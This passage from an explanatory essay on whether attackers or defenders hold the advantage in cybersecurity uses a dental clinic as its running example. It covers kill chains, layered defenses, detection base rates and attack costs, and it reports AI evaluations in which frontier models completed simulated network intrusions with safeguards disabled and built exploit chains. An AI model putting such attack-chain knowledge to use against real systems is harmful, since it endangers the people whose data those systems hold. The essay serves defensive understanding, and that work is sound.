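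Results from Linux suggest that the number of flaws found depends a good deal on the model used. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 kernel flaws, each of which let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control over it, and wrote a patch for each. According to Bot Mutiny, an earlier OpenAI model with the same harness had produced working exploits for only 166. Some of the difference comes from the newer model being better at building exploits as well as finding flaws. Still, a defender who had used the earlier model until it found nothing more could easily have believed that the kernel had almost no flaws left. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, adds that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, so here too searchers'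 findings overlapped considerably.

In February 2024, Google's report *Secure, Empower, Advance: How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma* predicted that AI would favor defenders by letting them detect threats and find and fix flaws on a much larger scale. The prediction has held up well for finding flaws in a few well-staffed projects such as Firefox. But AI has also made it much easier to turn flaws into exploits, and OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers.

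Restricting access in this way gives defenders a head start. In the ten-flaw model, if the defender's new tools find eight flaws while the attacker's older ones find two, the attacker knows of an average of 0.4 flaws that the defender has missed. Once the attacker also finds eight, the average rises to 1.6. The head start therefore produces a lasting advantage only if the defender uses it to find nearly all the flaws.

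Most software also gets far less attention than Firefox. The company behind the dental clinic's booking program may never have searched it properly for vulnerabilities, which would put it at the left end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where better tools for both sides help the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies their argument to organizations that lag behind in security, and notes that attackers already have more vulnerabilities than they can exploit. Removing some of them therefore makes little difference.

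### New code and new flaws

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also says that the number of vulnerabilities is finite "for any fixed system", but most systems change. Of the 140 flaws that Ozment and Schechter studied, 53 had entered OpenBSD after the study period began. Mozilla moved Firefox to a faster release cycle in September 2026, which gets both fixes and new mistakes to users sooner.

Searching for flaws still helps when new ones keep arriving, but the new flaws limit how few can remain. Suppose each release adds 20 flaws, and before each release the defender finds and fixes a fixed share of those present. If the share is 50 percent, the number left after each search settles at 20, because the next release brings the total to 40 and the search then removes half. If the share is 90 percent, the number settles at about 2. With r new flaws per release and a share f found, it settles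 at r(1 − f)/f. Better searching can make this number very small, but it reaches zero only if the search misses nothing.

AI may change both r and f. If programmers use it to write twice as much code with the same density of mistakes, r doubles, but with f at 90 percent, the number of flaws left after each search rises only from about 2 to about 4. A fall in f would be worse. Mozilla warns in a footnote to *The zero-days are numbered* that AI-assisted development could produce code too complicated for people to understand, with bugs that grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. If f fell back to 50 percent as a result while r stayed doubled, 40 flaws would remain after each search, twice as many as before the better tools arrived. Mozilla therefore considers it essential to keep code understandable to people, especially in browsers and operating systems.

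## Why one flaw is rarely enough for an intrusion

Software that keeps changing usually contains a few flaws, however carefully its developers look for them. But at the dental clinic, the flaw in handling overlong names gives an attacker access only to the booking server. The attacker needs several more steps to copy the patient records from the other machine. The break-in and these later steps make up the attack chain.

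### The kill chain

The best-known account of such a chain comes from Lockheed Martin, an American weapons manufacturer. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) adapts the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine on finding and striking targets, and divides an intrusion into seven phases. The table applies these phases to the clinic and gives one of the defenses the paper lists for each.

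| Phase | What the intruder does at the clinic | One defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Picks the clinic and learns which booking program it uses | Records of who visits the website |
| Weaponization | Packages an exploit with a remote-control program | Network monitoring that recognizes the packaging |
| Delivery | Sends the package to the booking server | A filter on incoming traffic |
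| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to make the server run commands | The patch |
| Installation | Leaves the remote-control program on the server | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to that program | A firewall that blocks the connection |
| Actions on objectives | Finds the patient records and copies them | A log of who opens which files |

The intruder has to get through all seven phases, so one working countermeasure is enough to stop the attempt. This reverses the slogan, in which the defender is the one who has to succeed every time. A zero-day is also less useful than it seems, since a new exploit helps the intruder only in the fourth phase. Defenders who recognize the intruder's delivery server or remote-control program can stop an attack even if they have never seen the exploit.

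Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with an intruder who attacks the same company in December, March and June. In December the company blocks the delivery and discovers a zero-day exploit by studying the failed attack. In March the intruder reuses the exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route. These get past the defenses that worked in December, but another countermeasure stops the attempt. By June the company has countermeasures for every phase from weaponization to command and control.

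They concluded that such intruders have no inherent advantage. Their argument works best against someone who keeps attacking the same company with the same tools. They also assumed that intruders had to reuse tools to keep costs down, but an AI system that writes new ones cheaply makes this less necessary. A criminal who attacks the clinic only once gives it no earlier attempts to learn from. Some intrusions also skip phases, since someone who logs in with a stolen password needs no exploit and may not have to install anything.

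### Five missed chances at Equifax

In 2017, intruders completed an attack chain at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. According to *Data Protection* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), they entered through a website that handled disputes over credit records and took personal information about at least 145.5 million people. They used a publicly known flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites. A patch had been available for about two months.

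Equifax had at least five chances to stop them or limit the damage:

1. It could have installed the patch. But its list of administrators who should receive warnings about new flaws was out of date, as TechTarget's *What the GAO Report missed about the Equifax data breach* notes.
2. It could have found the flaw itself. According to Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach*, the company's own systems missed it.
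3. It could have kept its databases separate. The intruders found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move from the website's databases to dozens of unrelated ones.
4. It could have limited how many database queries one address could make. There was no limit, and the intruders made about 9,000.
5. It could have noticed the data leaving. The equipment for inspecting encrypted traffic depended on a digital certificate that had expired, and nobody renewed it for 19 months, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*.

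The intruders stayed for 76 days. One flaw let them in, but that flaw alone didn't give them the data of 145.5 million people. The patch would have kept them out, and the last three measures would probably have made the theft smaller or shorter.

Equifax is weak evidence about how often defenses interrupt an attack, though, because government auditors investigate intrusions in which every defense failed, and hardly anyone hears about the ones that a query limit stopped in the first hour.

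### Retries, paths and choke points

Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of the seven phases, independently of the others. The chance of completing all seven is 0.8^7, or about 21 percent, so even an attacker who is good at every step usually fails.

That figure is for a single attempt, and a failed step often does the attacker little harm. With two tries at each step, each step succeeds 96 percent of the time and the whole chain 75 percent. With three tries, the chain succeeds 95 percent of the time. Much of this gain comes from being able to resume at the step that failed. Three attempts that each started from the beginning would give only a 51 percent chance of success.

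Retries help only when an attempt failed by chance. If the clinic has installed the patch, the same exploit will fail every time. Suppose "80 percent" means that 80 percent of clinics are weak at each step. An attacker who wants this clinic's records still has a 21 percent chance, however often they try. But a criminal who will take any clinic's records can attack a thousand clinics and expect to succeed at 210. The slogan fits this second attacker much better.

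Retries also become riskier later in the chain, because each failure inside the clinic's network gives someone a chance to notice the attacker. If every failure has a 50 percent chance of ending the campaign, unlimited retries raise the seven-step attacker's chance of success to only 44 percent.

The attacker can also look for another way in. If there are 50 independent paths to the goal, each with a 21 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 130,000. Even with only ten paths, the attacker has a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

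The Cloud Security Alliance, in *Core Collapse* (2026), combines layers and paths in one formula. The Alliance, an industry association, describes a breach as an "OR of ANDs": the attacker can use the first path or the second or any other, but on the chosen path must get past the first layer and the second and all the rest. If b is the chance of getting past a layer, then

P(breach) = 1 − ∏<sub>paths</sub> (1 − ∏<sub>layers</sub> b).

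The inner product is the chance that one path works, and the outer product is the chance that every path fails. If each of three layers lets an attacker through 10 percent of the time, a path works 0.1 percent of the time. With 100 such paths, the chance of a breach is 9.5 percent. The Alliance chose these numbers to illustrate the formula and did not measure them.

The defender could cut the 9.5 percent chance of a breach to about 1 percent by adding a fourth, equally good layer to every path, or by closing 90 of the 100 paths. But if 99 paths have four layers and a forgotten test server has only one, the chance is 11 percent.

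The Alliance gives a similar example with two paths to a company's data. One is a direct attack on a well-protected database. The other starts by deceiving a developer whose home computer stores a work password. The Alliance puts the first path's chance at one in a billion, although its own figures multiply to one in ten billion. The second path's chance is about one in 2,200. Almost all the risk comes from the developer's computer, so strengthening the database further would barely reduce it.

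In real networks, paths overlap, and a step that many of them share is a choke point. Suppose all 50 of the seven-step paths end at the same records server, and the defender cuts the attacker's chance of completing that last step from 80 percent to 5 percent. The attacker's overall chance is then at most 5 percent, however many ways there are to reach the server. If the 50 paths had separate last steps, the defender would have to cut the chance of completing each one to 0.4 percent to get the same result.

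Some defenses cover many paths at once. The Cloud Security Alliance mentions both multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and filters on data leaving the network. Equifax's traffic inspection was at a choke point because the intruders had to get their copies of the records out of the network. A filter on outgoing data does much less against someone who wants to destroy the records.

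### Layers that fail together

Defense in depth means having several protective layers, so that the failure of one isn't enough for the attacker to reach their goal. Two locks provide depth only if they are on the same door, because a burglar facing two doors with one lock each has to open only one. Encrypting a clinic's patient records adds a layer only if an intruder who has taken over the server can't also get the key from it.

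The formula multiplies the layers' probabilities, which assumes that the layers fail independently. In a draft textbook chapter, Schneider (2007), a computer scientist, explained why this assumption suits accidents better than attacks. Engineers guard against breakdowns by running copies of a component on separate machines, which seldom fail at the same moment. But an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others. If the component holds secrets, extra copies also give the attacker more places to steal them from.

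Even a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of layering defenses. Suppose an intruder gets past each of three layers 10 percent of the time. If the layers are independent, the intruder gets past all three 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose one administrator runs all three, and 2 of each layer's 10 percentage points come from intruders stealing that administrator's password. The chance of getting past all three rises to about 2.05 percent, about 20 times as high, even though the chance of getting past any single layer is still 10 percent. Adding a fourth layer under the same administrator would reduce the chance only to about 2.004 percent.

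A shared supplier causes the same problem. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that a typical business application may rely on hundreds of outside software components, and that an attacker who corrupts one popular component can gain a way into thousands of organizations. If the clinic's firewall and records server both contain that component, they may fail together.

Layers of defense can also fail together when people make the same mistake in maintaining them. An expired certificate kept Equifax's equipment from inspecting encrypted traffic. According to the House Oversight Committee, it was one of more than 300 certificates the company had let expire, including 79 for monitoring its most important internet domains. More monitoring equipment would have helped little if the company had let those certificates expire too.

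Depth also affects which flaws the defender has to fix. Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that people find, and Schneider argued that a system can be secure even if some of its flaws are never fixed or even found. The defender has to remove the flaws that its likely attackers could exploit, or limit the damage from them. Schneider warned that a flaw nobody can exploit today may become exploitable later.

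AI has made this warning more pressing. In May 2026, the internet company Cloudflare said that Claude Mythos Preview could combine low-severity flaws into more serious exploits (Tarre 2026, *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare*). A defender who ranks each flaw separately could easily put off fixing one that an attacker needs for such an exploit.

### How far AI systems get

To test whether AI models can complete whole attack chains, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed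 Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the chain 60 percent of the time would succeed at each step 98.4 percent of the time, and one that completed it 30 percent of the time would succeed at each step 96.3 percent of the time. So on a long chain, a small improvement at each step can double the completion rate, although with only ten attempts each, the difference between these two models could be luck. The same calculation gives 84 percent per step for Cooling Tower. Its steps must be much harder on average, so the number of steps in a chain is a poor measure of how well the chain protects the goal.

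Both networks were undefended, and the models started with access to them. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger protections, and its builders planted no route to the goal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with attacks.

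Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were much below 80 percent, but they don't prove that it always succeeds.

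Zorz also lists several ways Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

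Because of the router mistake, the models completed a shorter chain than AISI intended. The mistake also shows how hard it is to account for every path. A security company had helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its design, yet the network still contained an unintended shortcut.

Another set of tests suggests that AI systems have improved less at staying hidden than at attacking networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model an average score of 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the model scored 52 percent, up from 51 percent. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result, because "hardened" can mean many things and Zero Energy had some protections turned off.

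AI systems can also build chains within a single program. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built in the laboratory. The table follows the summary in The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

| Target | What the attack could do | What it needed |
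| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome browser on a Mac | Run programs on the computer | One click or page load |
| Safari browser | Read data from other sites where the user was signed in | One visit to a malicious page |
| Android phone | Copy photos and other data from a locked phone | Physical access to the phone |
| Windows server | Crash the server and keep it down | A particular network feature in use |
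| Linux server | Take complete control, with no login or user action | A particular network feature in use |

Anthropic reported the flaws to the developers, who have fixed them. The company said the work took little human involvement, but The Hacker News points out that Anthropic did not specify what people did at each step.

The Chrome attack used four flaws in turn, so it would have failed if Google had fixed any one of them. But Anthropic reported 62 serious flaws in Chrome, 13 of which let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. If Google fixes one of the 13, an attacker may be able to substitute another. Even after using all four flaws, an intruder has completed only the exploitation phase of the kill chain and still has to find and copy whatever they came for.

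The Linux attack comes closest to fitting the slogan. The Hacker News lists a single vulnerability for it, and the attack gave complete control of the server. If the clinic kept its patient records on such a server, one flaw could be enough.

The AI-assisted attacks that organizations are reporting look less sophisticated. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in such attacks since September, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Many of them used ready-made attack software with cheap AI models that anyone can download. Such models may still be well behind the best ones. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, whose developer planned to make it downloadable, did significantly worse than the leading models on The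 Last Ones.

Attackers can benefit from AI without finding any new flaws. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes the danger as greater across the whole kill chain than in exploit development. The NCSC found that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and letting them attack on a larger scale. They can therefore retry more often and try more paths and targets. Martin reports that this leaves organizations that neglect basic protections with less margin for error.

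## Detection, and the intruder who must avoid every mistake

Each step in an attack chain gives the defender a chance to detect the intruder as well as to block them. Bejtlich (2009) based his reply to the slogan on this point. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, he reduced the debate to two slides, one for each dilemma. In the intruder's dilemma, the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to begin a response.

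For this to protect anyone, four things have to be true:

1. Intruders leave signs of what they do.
2. The defender can see those signs.
3. One sign is enough to make the defender respond.
4. The response comes before the harm.

Bejtlich himself wrote that detection depends on how much security teams can see, which they often can't control because other people in the organization own the computers. He also observed that an intrusion becomes easier to notice as it spreads to more machines.

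### The chance of staying unseen

Suppose the defender has a chance d of noticing the intruder at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that the intruder takes k steps unseen is

(1 − d)^k.

| Chance of detection per step | Unseen after 5 steps | Unseen after 20 steps | Unseen after 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

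A defender who notices one step in ten will probably catch an intruder who takes 20 steps, but a defender who notices one in a hundred probably won't. Whether the intruder's dilemma holds therefore depends on how good each company's monitoring is.

The formula is too optimistic when monitoring is uneven. Suppose a chain of clinics has a 20 percent chance of noticing each step an intruder takes at half its sites and no chance at the other half. Using the average of 10 percent, the formula gives the intruder a 12 percent chance of taking 20 steps unseen, but an intruder who picks a site at random has a 51 percent chance. An intruder who knows which sites have no monitoring can stay unseen indefinitely.

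### What intruders leave behind and who can see it

Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a blog post by someone who writes detection rules for a living, argues that defenders can detect an intruder in all but one phase of the kill chain. Defenders can also notice signs of an attack without an alarm. An engineer discovered the XZ Utils backdoor, malicious code hidden in a common compression tool, after noticing that logins had become slightly slower.

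Because intruders don't know their way around a network, they also do things that defenders can detect. Zeltser's *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* quotes the security specialist David Bianco, who pointed out in 2023 that attackers usually have imperfect knowledge of the network they are in.

In a November 2021 break-in at an American supercomputing center, the alerts began only after the intruder was inside. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the attack from the center's records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* At 3:42 a.m. the intruder got into a database through an account that had no password, which set off no alert. Two minutes later the intruder set off an alert by using the machine to scan 250 outside computers. By 7:11, when an analyst cut the machine off, the attack had produced 1,101 alerts. Yang and colleagues note that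 the center might have had trouble detecting an intruder who got in and then did nothing.

Network alerts exposed seven of the center's 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users, outsiders or other tools discovered the remaining four, in which intruders, for example, stole a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails. The study covered only network alerts, so it understates what the center could detect.

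An intruder who logs in with a stolen password is harder to detect, because their activity looks like an employee's. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report*, which draws on more than 750 incidents, found that weaknesses in how organizations manage accounts and logins played a material role in nearly 90 percent of its investigations.

Some machines record almost nothing. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, reports in *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that spies now favor routers and similar devices that can't run ordinary monitoring software. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them hidden access to such devices, stayed for an average of 393 days. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find an intruder, they can no longer tell how the break-in happened. Some intruders also erase logs, as Schell's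 tiger team did on Multics. Mandiant recommends immediately copying each log to a separate machine.

Keeping logs for longer also gives the defender a second chance to detect an intruder. Bejtlich's follow-up post, *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), recommended searching old records whenever analysts learn of a new sign of intrusion. This works only if the records still exist. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the annual review of another security company, Sophos, found that some firewalls keep logs for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours.

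Even a well-run organization may detect very little of what an intruder does. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks, runs tests in which a "red team" plays the intruder. CISA (2023) describes a test in which an organization with mature defenses never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. CISA (2024) describes a test at a federal civilian organization and attributes poor detection there to inadequate log collection, bureaucracy and a habit of looking only for activity already known to be bad.

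### Why one sign may not be enough

Suppose a clinic's network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious. A detector that flags 99 percent of the malicious events and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones will produce about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1 percent of its alerts will be true. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the clinic would need ten or eleven full-time analysts.

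When attacks are rare, most alarms from even an accurate detector are false, which is known as the base-rate problem. Making the detector flag every malicious event would add one true alert every ten days, while cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would remove 900 false alerts every day.

Axelsson worked through a similar case in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office with two intrusions a day, each affecting ten of its million daily log records. If a detector caught 70 percent of intrusions and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, 58 percent of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. Several detectors in the published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for such an office.

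Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention well before that point. He had no experiments from computer security to draw on, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators stop trusting a device when half of its alarms are false. Burglars had long known to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards were used to false alarms.

The supercomputing center's figures are worse than Axelsson's. The center recorded 14.4 million alerts over roughly 19 months, and 1,114 of them, or one in 13,000, came from successful attacks. At least 27 percent came from failed attacks. Another 49 percent had innocent explanations, such as the center's own security scans, and Yang and colleagues couldn't explain the rest. Automatic blocking handled 45 percent of the alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

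But the 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from the database break-in. An average machine at the center produced 0.14 alerts in four hours, so the break-in stood out as soon as anyone counted alerts by machine. The quietest of the three attacks, in which someone used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, produced a single alert. The center still caught it because it had written a rule to detect this kind of mining after missing an earlier case. One sign can be enough to detect an attack if harmless activity rarely produces it, which is also why decoys make good alarms.

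Combining signs helps for the same reason. In the example with a million events, one alert means a 1 percent chance of an attack. If a second, equally accurate and independent detector flags the same event, the chance rises to 91 percent. In practice, the same odd but harmless program may set off both detectors, and then the second alert adds little. Defenders can also wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between responding to every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all. However, the intruder can use the waiting time.

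People also fail to act on signs they have seen. Yang and colleagues cite the American retailer Target, whose staff didn't heed alerts before a major data breach. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an organization that found evidence of the red team's early activity but didn't act on it promptly. The team later took over the organization's network.

Analysts can judge alarms fairly well without understanding what caused them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts at a European security center six cases built from real alarms. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false 83 percent of the time, but only 39 percent of their explanations identified the actual cause. An analyst who is right about an alarm but wrong about its cause may clean the wrong machine. The study covered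 only 12 people at one center, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to other teams.

In a follow-up post, Bejtlich made a weaker and more plausible claim than on his slide. He wrote that a sign of intrusion should start an analysis, and that the analyst needs further evidence before declaring an incident. So the intruder's dilemma holds only where the defender has few enough signs to investigate.

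### Alarm thresholds against an attacker who adapts

Many detectors score each event by how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. Attackers, unlike equipment faults, respond to the detector, so the defender can't simply choose the threshold that minimizes the total harm from missed attacks and false alarms. Axelsson pointed out that attackers can study a commercial product's rules and vary their methods to avoid them, or slowly train a learning detector to classify malicious activity as normal.

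Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, treat the choice as a Stackelberg game. The defender sets a threshold on each system, which fixes f, the chance that its detector misses an attack. The attacker learns these values and chooses a set of systems, A, to attack. If any detector in A raises an alarm, the defender stops the attack. The defender's expected loss is

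D(A) × ∏<sub>s in A</sub> f<sub>s</sub> + the cost of investigating false alarms on all systems,

where D(A) is the damage from an undetected attack on A. The product is the earlier formula with a different miss rate for each step.

Suppose an undetected attack would cost the clinic $100,000 on the records server, $20,000 on the booking server and $120,000 on both, and each detector misses 20 percent of attacks. The attacker can expect to do $20,000 of damage by attacking the records server alone, $4,000 by attacking the booking server alone, and $4,800 by attacking both, since both detectors would have to miss. The attacker therefore chooses the records server, and it would still be the best target if the clinic let the booking server's detector miss 80 percent of attacks. That detector would then raise fewer false alarms, and the clinic could use the time saved to run a more sensitive detector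 on the records server.

Laszka and colleagues prove more generally that, with the best thresholds, every system is included in at least one of the attacker's best choices of targets. If a system is in none of them, its detector is more sensitive than it needs to be. Using the best single threshold for all systems instead raised the defender's losses by at least 8 percent in an example with three computers, and by at least 18 percent in a model of a city's water network with 18 sensors.

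These gains depend on the defender knowing what each system is worth to the attacker. The model also assumes that an alarm stops the attack, but the alarms at Target did not.

### How long intruders stay and how fast they move

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Koreans working in companies' IT departments, the median was 122 days.

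Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34 percent, and the attackers told them in 14 percent. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment, the attackers told the victim 44 percent of the time. A short dwell time can therefore mean either that the defender detected the intrusion quickly or that the attacker finished quickly and revealed it.

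The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time criminals take to move from the first machine they break into to another. The table compares its figures with those of the other companies.

| Company | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant | Median dwell time | 14 days |
| Sophos | Median dwell time | 3 days |
| Sophos | Median time from entry to an attempt on the server that manages accounts | 3.4 hours |
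| Palo Alto Networks | Time from entry to data theft in the fastest cases | 72 minutes |
| CrowdStrike | Average breakout time | 29 minutes |
| CrowdStrike | Fastest breakout | 27 seconds |
| Mandiant | Median time from entry until a second criminal group has access | 22 seconds |

All four companies sell security services and choose which cases to count. Mandiant's figures cover targeted attacks. In Sophos's data, 84 percent of the victims had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69 percent of the cases came from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. Definitions change too. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's August study included automated attacks for the first time. The figures also exclude intruders who were never found, so the true typical stay could be longer than any of them.

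Most of the numbers also describe 2025, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in the autumn of 2026. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a fake video that the victim reported.

An intruder can gain as much from moving faster as from hiding better, because the defender has to notice the attack early enough to stop it. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, the harm comes at the last one, and the defender has a 10 percent chance of noticing each step. The defender then has an 88 percent chance of noticing at least one step. But if the intruder can take ten more steps while the defender responds, the defender must notice one of the first ten, and the chance of stopping the attack is 65 percent. If the intruder can take 18 more steps, the chance is 19 percent.

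In Sophos's cases, intruders stole data about 79 hours after the attack began and only 1.87 hours before anyone detected the attack. If that gap is typical, detection two hours earlier would have prevented many of the thefts. Attackers also choose when to act. They launched 88 percent of the ransomware in Sophos's data outside the victim's business hours. The supercomputing center discovered most attacks during the working day, even though it has staff on duty day and night.

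One answer, which Kutscher (2026) recommends in *M-Trends 2026*, is to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a serious attack to come, because the first intruder may hand over access within seconds. This makes sense given that speed, but it also means more urgent alerts, most of them false. Automatic blocking avoids the wait for an analyst and suits cases where a mistake does little harm, such as when the supercomputing center blocks a stranger's address. A clinic that automatically shut down its records server after every alert would cause the kind of disruption it was trying to prevent.

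### Harm that detection can't undo

Detection does little good when an attacker's first successful step does the harm. Magonia's post calls the defender's dilemma a myth but acknowledges that some attacks steal passwords the moment they run. A clinic can change a stolen password if it notices in time, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis secret again. CrowdStrike reports that a North Korean group stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in a single theft, and no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

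Bejtlich argued that short stays and small thefts, though harder to detect, are good for the defender. That is true when damage grows with time, as it does for a spy who reads a company's email every day, but not when the intruder needs only one small file, such as the key that protects everything else.

Attackers can also make reversible harm permanent. A clinic with a good backup of its records can recover from ransomware, so ransomware groups now look for backups and delete them first, according to Mandiant. Palo Alto Networks found that extortion by encryption had declined by 15 percent, as more criminals stole data without encrypting it. Theft is harder to notice than encryption, and restoring a backup does not undo it.

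Attacks on machinery often leave defenders more time, since physical processes can take a while to go wrong. Laszka and colleagues note that this delay gives defenders a chance to step in if they can trust their instruments. The Stuxnet worm reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges by slowly raising the pressure on them while the control room's displays showed normal readings.

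## What attack and defense cost

Defenders who can't fix every flaw or notice every intruder may still be able to make an attack cost more than it brings in. In *The worst truism in information security* (2018), Alex Gaynor, who works on defense, complained that the slogan sorts systems into secure and insecure. Every large system has flaws, so by that standard they are all insecure and security work looks pointless. Gaynor proposed instead that defenders are winning as long as finding a flaw and exploiting it undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth.

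Suppose the clinic's patient records are worth V to an attacker, breaking in costs C, and the clinic has a chance d of stopping the intruder in time. The attacker's expected profit is

(1 − d)V − C.

| Situation | V | C | d | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything on one server, no monitoring | $30,000 | $10,000 | 0% | $20,000 |
| Records on a second server, which needs a second exploit | $30,000 | $20,000 | 0% | $10,000 |
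| The same, with monitoring | $30,000 | $20,000 | 50% | −$5,000 |
| The same, but the monitoring is worse than the clinic thinks | $30,000 | $20,000 | 10% | $7,000 |
| Good monitoring, but a spy agency wants a minister's file | $500,000 | $20,000 | 50% | $230,000 |

By the third row, the clinic has made the attack unprofitable without removing any flaws. The last two rows show the mistakes Gaynor warned about, overrating one's detection and underrating the attacker. A defender who prepares for amateurs who use downloaded tools will do badly against Russian military intelligence. Gaynor also thought developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass and should have a red team measure the difficulty.

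C is the cost of the cheapest way in, which may not involve an exploit at all. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that in 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for one in Chrome. Few criminals need anything so expensive. According to Verizon figures cited in the paper, 22 percent of breaches began with stolen or misused passwords, 20 percent with a software flaw and 16 percent with phishing. The clinic gains little from a booking server that costs $20,000 to break into if an attacker can get a receptionist's password for $50.

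Pesoli and colleagues expected AI to make flaws much cheaper to find, but they did not expect the price of a reliable exploit chain to fall as much. OpenAI's Linux results from November suggest that exploits are getting cheaper too, although an exploit that works in a laboratory still falls short of what exploit brokers pay for.

### Why most weaknesses go unused

People with bad passwords aren't hacked constantly, as they would be if attackers always found the weakest point. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain why. In one survey, 20 percent of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and 90 percent reused passwords. Yet according to estimates, fewer than 5 percent of users had an account hijacked in a given year.

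Their explanation is that most online criminals attack people in bulk, and have to pay for all the failures as well as the successes. An attack on N people is profitable only if

(1 − s) × ∑ p<sub>i</sub>G<sub>i</sub> > C(N),

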